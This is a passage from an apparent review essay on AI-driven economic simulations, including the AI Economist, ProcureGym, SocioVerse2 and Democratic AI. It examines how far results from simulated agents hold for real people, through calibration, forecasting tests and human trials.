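Suppose the tax in the builder example drives the builder away with probability *q*. The average objective is then 70 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q*, which falls below the untaxed 40 only when *q* exceeds 75%. If evidence suggested that about one builder in ten would leave, a researcher could ignore exit when choosing between this tax and none, but ignoring exit might still matter when choosing between two similar taxes.

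Some published experiments already test whether a result depends on a particular feature of the environment. Zheng and colleagues tried six combinations of map, number of workers and starting positions, and the learned tax had the highest average score in all of them, so that result does not seem to depend on the geography. Leaving out trade did matter, because the learned tax beat Saez's formula only in the economy where workers traded. A useful next test would change the trading rules, as Chupilkin did, and check whether the learned tax still does best.

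The test needs a control, because any new part can make learning harder and change which method ranks first. To study inspections, for example, a researcher could also run a version in which the inspector moves around but cannot fine anyone. If the ranking changes there too, the fines did not cause the change.

Testing one part at a time can also miss how parts interact. A right to appeal, for example, may greatly reduce the damage bribery does. Even if the ranking stays the same, the size of an effect may change. If the builder had a 50% chance of leaving, the tax would still be better than no tax, but its advantage would shrink from 75% to 25%.

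## Whether simulated results hold for real people

A government cannot learn from a simulation alone how many builders a tax would really drive away. That takes evidence about people. Researchers have compared their simulations with such evidence in four ways, each closer to what a government needs to know:

- Calibration: the inputs, such as incomes or the number of boats, come from real data.
- Reproduction: the simulation generates a pattern already known from the real world.
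- Prediction: the simulation gets outcomes right that played no part in building it.
- Trial: a public policy found in the simulation works when researchers try it on people.

### Two models of the same village

Suppose a fishing village takes 20% of every catch as a levy. Each fisher works 40 hours a week and lands one crate an hour. One researcher assumes that fishers work less when they keep less, and sets weekly hours to 50 × (1 − levy). Another assumes that fishers stop once they have kept 32 crates, enough to live on, and sets weekly hours to 32 ÷ (1 − levy).

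| Model | Hours at a 20% levy | Hours at a 36% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers work less when they keep less | 40 | 32 |
| Fishers work until they have enough | 40 | 50 |

Both models use the true levy, reproduce the 40-hour week, and correctly predict next year's hours if the levy stays the same. But if the village raises the levy to 36% to protect the fish, one model predicts a fifth less fishing and the other predicts a quarter more.

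Economists call this an identification problem, which Rawat describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that fit equally well. More years of records would help only if the levy had changed at some point. A trial in which some fishers paid 36% would also help, although people might respond differently if everyone paid it for ten years.

### Real inputs and familiar patterns

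Calibration is common, but a simulator can use a lot of real data and still depend on a guess. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates China's national drug procurement, in which firms bid for contracts to supply hospitals. The price ceilings, volumes and list of bidders come from real records, but firms keep their production costs secret, so the program draws them at random. For a large maker of generic drugs, the cost is between 11.5% and 20% of the price ceiling. A firm's cost sets the lowest bid it can make, so it matters at least as much as the recorded data. Lazri and colleagues' simulators also use real data, but resampling has widened the gaps between groups.

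A good example of reproduction is the Chicago experiment that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran in *SOCIOVERSE2*, a platform for social simulation. They took the city's population from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and then let language-model agents decide whether and where to move. Their main measure was the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. The index between Black and white residents fell from 0.835 in the census to 0.716 after the random moves. After 15 steps it had risen to 0.782, so the agents had reversed about half of the drop.

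A much simpler rule, under which households want at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group, reached 0.788 when households picked the best destination nearby. The language-model agents did better than any simple rule on three indices taken together, which also covered Hispanic and Asian residents. But on the index between Black and white residents, two very different accounts of why people move produce almost the same level of segregation, and they might predict different effects from a housing subsidy. The pattern also depended on including race in the prompts. When the researchers removed it in a test on part of the city, segregation fell instead of rising.

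The same platform's simulated German car buyers matched the monthly market shares of 13 brand groups to within 0.44 percentage points on average. The program had used the real shares to adjust the simulated ones, so the match does not show that it can forecast them. Zhang and colleagues call the result a reconstruction.

### Predicting official statistics

Language-model agents are hard to test on past events because the outcome may be in the model's training text. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested some forecasts on months after the training text ended. In one case, 300 simulated firms answered the questions behind the US purchasing managers' index, a monthly measure of manufacturing activity. Over 32 such months, the average forecast error was 0.892 points, barely better than the 0.894 from repeating the previous month's figure.

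Simulated households did better at predicting US consumer confidence. From April to June 2026, their average error was about 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 points from simply repeating the previous month's official figure. Three months are too few to establish much, and the forecast itself uses the previous month's figure as an input.

Even a long run of good forecasts would not solve the village's problem, because these forecasts assume that institutions stay roughly as they are. Both models of the fishers correctly predicted another 40-hour week under that assumption.

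### Predicting who wins drug contracts

SocioVerse2's procurement case comes closer to testing an institution. In the Chinese procurement programme, the government sets a price ceiling and the number of winners, and the firms with the lowest bids share a guaranteed volume of sales. In ProcureGym, only the firms learn. Zhang and colleagues added a government that learns to maximise social welfare and a hospital agent that learns how much demand to report and how to buy. They trained these agents separately in 325 markets from seven historical rounds, then compared the simulated winners with the real ones.

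F1 measures how well the two lists of winners match. It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have no firm in common. The other rows of the table show medians across the 325 markets.

| | Random choices | Only firms learn | Government, hospitals and firms learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with historical winners (F1) | Lower than 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| Social welfare, million yuan | 118 | 229 | 291 |
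| Firms' profit, million yuan | 79 | 189 | 253 |
| Hospitals' utility, at most 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

Firms controlled by a language model or by fixed rules also matched history less well than firms that learned. In Wang and colleagues' own test, which used a different score, simulations with learning firms identified 75% of winners correctly, compared with 66% for language-model firms and 64% for rule-based firms.

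Guessing would score fairly high in most of these markets, because between 50% and 80% of bidders won. If two of three bidders win, picking two at random identifies 67% of the winners on average. A score of 0.790 probably reflects some knowledge of the market, but much less than it would if one bidder in ten won.

The advantage of 0.006 over the firms-only version is too small to show that adding the government and hospitals improved the prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents in each market with only one random seed. They evaluated the result over 1,000 episodes, but these all used the same trained policies, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

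The large gains in the other three rows compare one simulation with another, so they are not evidence about China. We should expect hospitals to do better once they can pursue their own goal. Zhang and colleagues also chose among saved versions of the agents by how well each served all three parties. A more demanding test would train the agents on the rules of one bidding round, then check whether they predict how bids moved in a later round with different rules.

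### Learned taxes with human taxpayers

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested one of the AI Economist's tax schedules on people. Online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played a five-minute version of the gathering and building game in groups of four. They played once under each of four systems, in random order: no tax, the US-style schedule, Saez's formula and the learned schedule. Their pay depended partly on how well they did and averaged about $20 an hour.

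In the first batch of 57 games, with 58 participants, the learned schedule scored about as well as Saez's formula on equality × productivity and significantly better than no tax. In the second batch of 68 games, with 57 participants, Zheng and colleagues compared utilities weighted towards the poorer players, and the learned schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives.

It is encouraging that a schedule learned entirely from simulated workers did this well with people. However, Zheng and colleagues had to remove trade from the game because they could not find a way of trading that players could use easily. In the simulation, the effect of taxes on trade explained much of the learned schedule's advantage over Saez's formula, so the advantage in the second batch must have another cause, and the trial did not test the original explanation. People also earned less than the simulated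 workers, so the researchers divided the income bracket limits by three.

Human players blocked one another's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Results varied widely from game to game.

Zheng and colleagues' rule for excluding games is another weakness. They dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games with bad connections or idle players, but a tax that discouraged people from working could also push a game below the limit, and dropping that game would hide the tax's harm.

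### A model of reputation in Clean Up

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used Clean Up, where someone has to leave the orchard and clean the river before apples can grow. They gave each agent a concern for its reputation by changing its reward:

reward = points from the game − *a* × (amount by which the agent cleans less than average) − *b* × (amount by which it cleans more than average)

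McKee and colleagues studied agents and people in two conditions, one where players could tell who had cleaned and one where they were largely anonymous. They trained 120 agents for each condition and recruited 120 people, who played seven episodes in each condition in groups of five. They weighted the agents' dislike of being seen to do less than the others about 15 times as heavily as their dislike of being seen to do more.

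Identifiable agents cleaned more, which is unsurprising because their reward encouraged it. They also took turns at the river more often and kept less to their own stretches of it, which was the more interesting prediction. Human groups changed in the same directions when they were identifiable. They also collected more apples, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

The model predicted the direction of these changes much better than their strength. The published test statistics imply that, after setting aside other factors, identifiability explains about 71% of the variation in turn-taking among agents but only about 9% among people. Other motives might also produce turn-taking. Still, letting everyone see who has cleaned is an information rule in Ostrom's sense, and the model correctly predicted what kind of arrangement people would develop under it, a type of test few simulations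 have passed.

### A redistribution rule put to the vote

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial. Four people repeatedly decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer.

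Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. Three traditional rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

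Each rule has a drawback. Equal sharing rewards people who contribute nothing, the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality, and the liberal egalitarian rule gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted.
2. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players.
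3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for further paid rounds.
4. They added the new data to the virtual players and repeated the process.

The learned rule beat every rival rule overall. It resembles the liberal egalitarian rule but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half their coins.

| Rival | Voters | Share preferring the learned rule |
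|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 244 | 63% |
| Rule learned from reward-maximising players | 736 | 57% |

The last row is the most important for simulation research. Koster and colleagues repeated the search with virtual players that maximised their own reward instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, the resulting rule paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When all four started with the same amount, the rules learned from the two kinds of virtual player did about equally well. Selfish learning agents were therefore a reasonable substitute for people in equal groups but not in unequal ones, which are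 the groups that matter for redistribution.

The trial's main limit is its narrow measure of success, winning votes in a short online game. The learned rule also had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian one when inequality was greatest. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could let a majority exploit a minority, and they do not propose that an AI system should govern. They recorded no personal information about the players, so they could not test whether the rule was equally popular with different demographic groups.

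The approach has since worked in a second game. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used simulated players that imitated people to train a planner to allocate resources, which recipients could either repay with interest or keep. Its allocations encouraged real participants to continue contributing.

### What learning adds to hand-written rules

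When a new tax is introduced, a household in an agent-based model keeps following the rule its modeller wrote, whereas a household that learns can work less, move its income to another year or change occupation. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method therefore avoids both arbitrary behavioural rules and Lucas's objection to predicting from past behaviour.

Learning agents can respond to a reform in ways the programmer did not anticipate, but the modeller still has to choose their reward, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a simulated fisher's reward is the crates it takes home minus (hours² ÷ 100). It will learn to work 50 × (1 − levy) hours, as in the first model of the village. If it instead gets a large penalty for taking home fewer than 32 crates and otherwise prefers to rest, it will learn to work 32 ÷ (1 − levy) hours, as in the second. A higher levy therefore makes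 the first fisher work less and the second work more, even though both learn perfectly well.

Training also pushes agents toward any advantage the program allows, whether or not it exists outside the program. ProcureGym's published profit formula may contain an example. Hospitals buy more than the guaranteed volume, and the program gives each firm a fixed share of these extra sales at a price based on its own bid, even if that bid lost.

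Suppose a firm's cost is 20 yuan per unit and the price ceiling is 100 yuan. Winning would guarantee it sales of 30 units, and it would sell another 15 whether it won or lost. If it wins with a bid of 40 yuan, it sells 45 units and earns 900 yuan. If it bids 100 yuan and loses, it sells 15 units but earns 1,200 yuan. This leaves out a further price adjustment, which can make losing even more attractive. The firm therefore has a reason to lose on purpose in the simulation, though a real hospital might buy from someone cheaper. A firm that simply adds a standard margin to its costs would not look for this loophole.

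A loophole that simulated agents exploit can be a weakness in the policy being tested rather than a flaw in the simulator. In the AI Economist, simulated workers reduced their tax by moving income between years, which revealed a weakness in the tax schedule that real taxpayers might also find. A researcher has to check whether real people would have the same option.

A planner can likewise exploit the habits of the particular players in its simulation. *Deep mechanism design* describes a remedy in which the players adapt quickly to each rule while the planner learns slowly over many different batches of players. This should make the rule less dependent on any one group, but it will not help if all the batches share a mistaken reward.

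Better optimisation can make agents worse at predicting behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that real bids are not always the most profitable ones. Their learning firms identified winners better than rule-based firms did, but the two predicted prices about equally well, explaining about 79% and 76% of the variation respectively. Koster and colleagues used simulated players that imitate people, a middle course between hand-written rules and pure reward-seeking. But this approach needs data from people who have already played something very similar, and few governments have such data for an untried reform.

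### Whose assumptions the simulator carries

A minister may sound more authoritative saying that an AI system tested millions of tax schedules than saying that four programmers chose a formula for happiness, even though both statements could describe the same study. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and use its results to hide this. Zhang and colleagues similarly worry that people could present simulation results as "evidence" for discriminatory policies.

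However, every analysis of a public policy rests on some model. Saez's formula comes from one, and an official who relies on experience uses one that nobody else can examine. Other people can run published code, change an assumption and see how the results change. For example, anyone who doubts the second model of the fishers can replace one line and see that the levy then has the opposite effect.

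This is a good argument for publishing code, but publishing helps only if somebody examines the code. The error in the open-source copy of Clean Up went unnoticed for years. Trained neural networks are also much harder to read than the code that trains them. Koster and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their rule no memory, so they could show in a simple chart how it divides the fund.

The final code also may not show how the researchers arrived at it. Zhang and colleagues' platform records each change to a study, but their case studies report only the version they finally accepted. If they had tried ten plausible versions and accepted the only one that favoured a policy, a reader who inspected that version would find nothing wrong with it. Publishing the results of the other nine would do more to keep the accepted result from seeming more authoritative than it is than publishing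 its code would.
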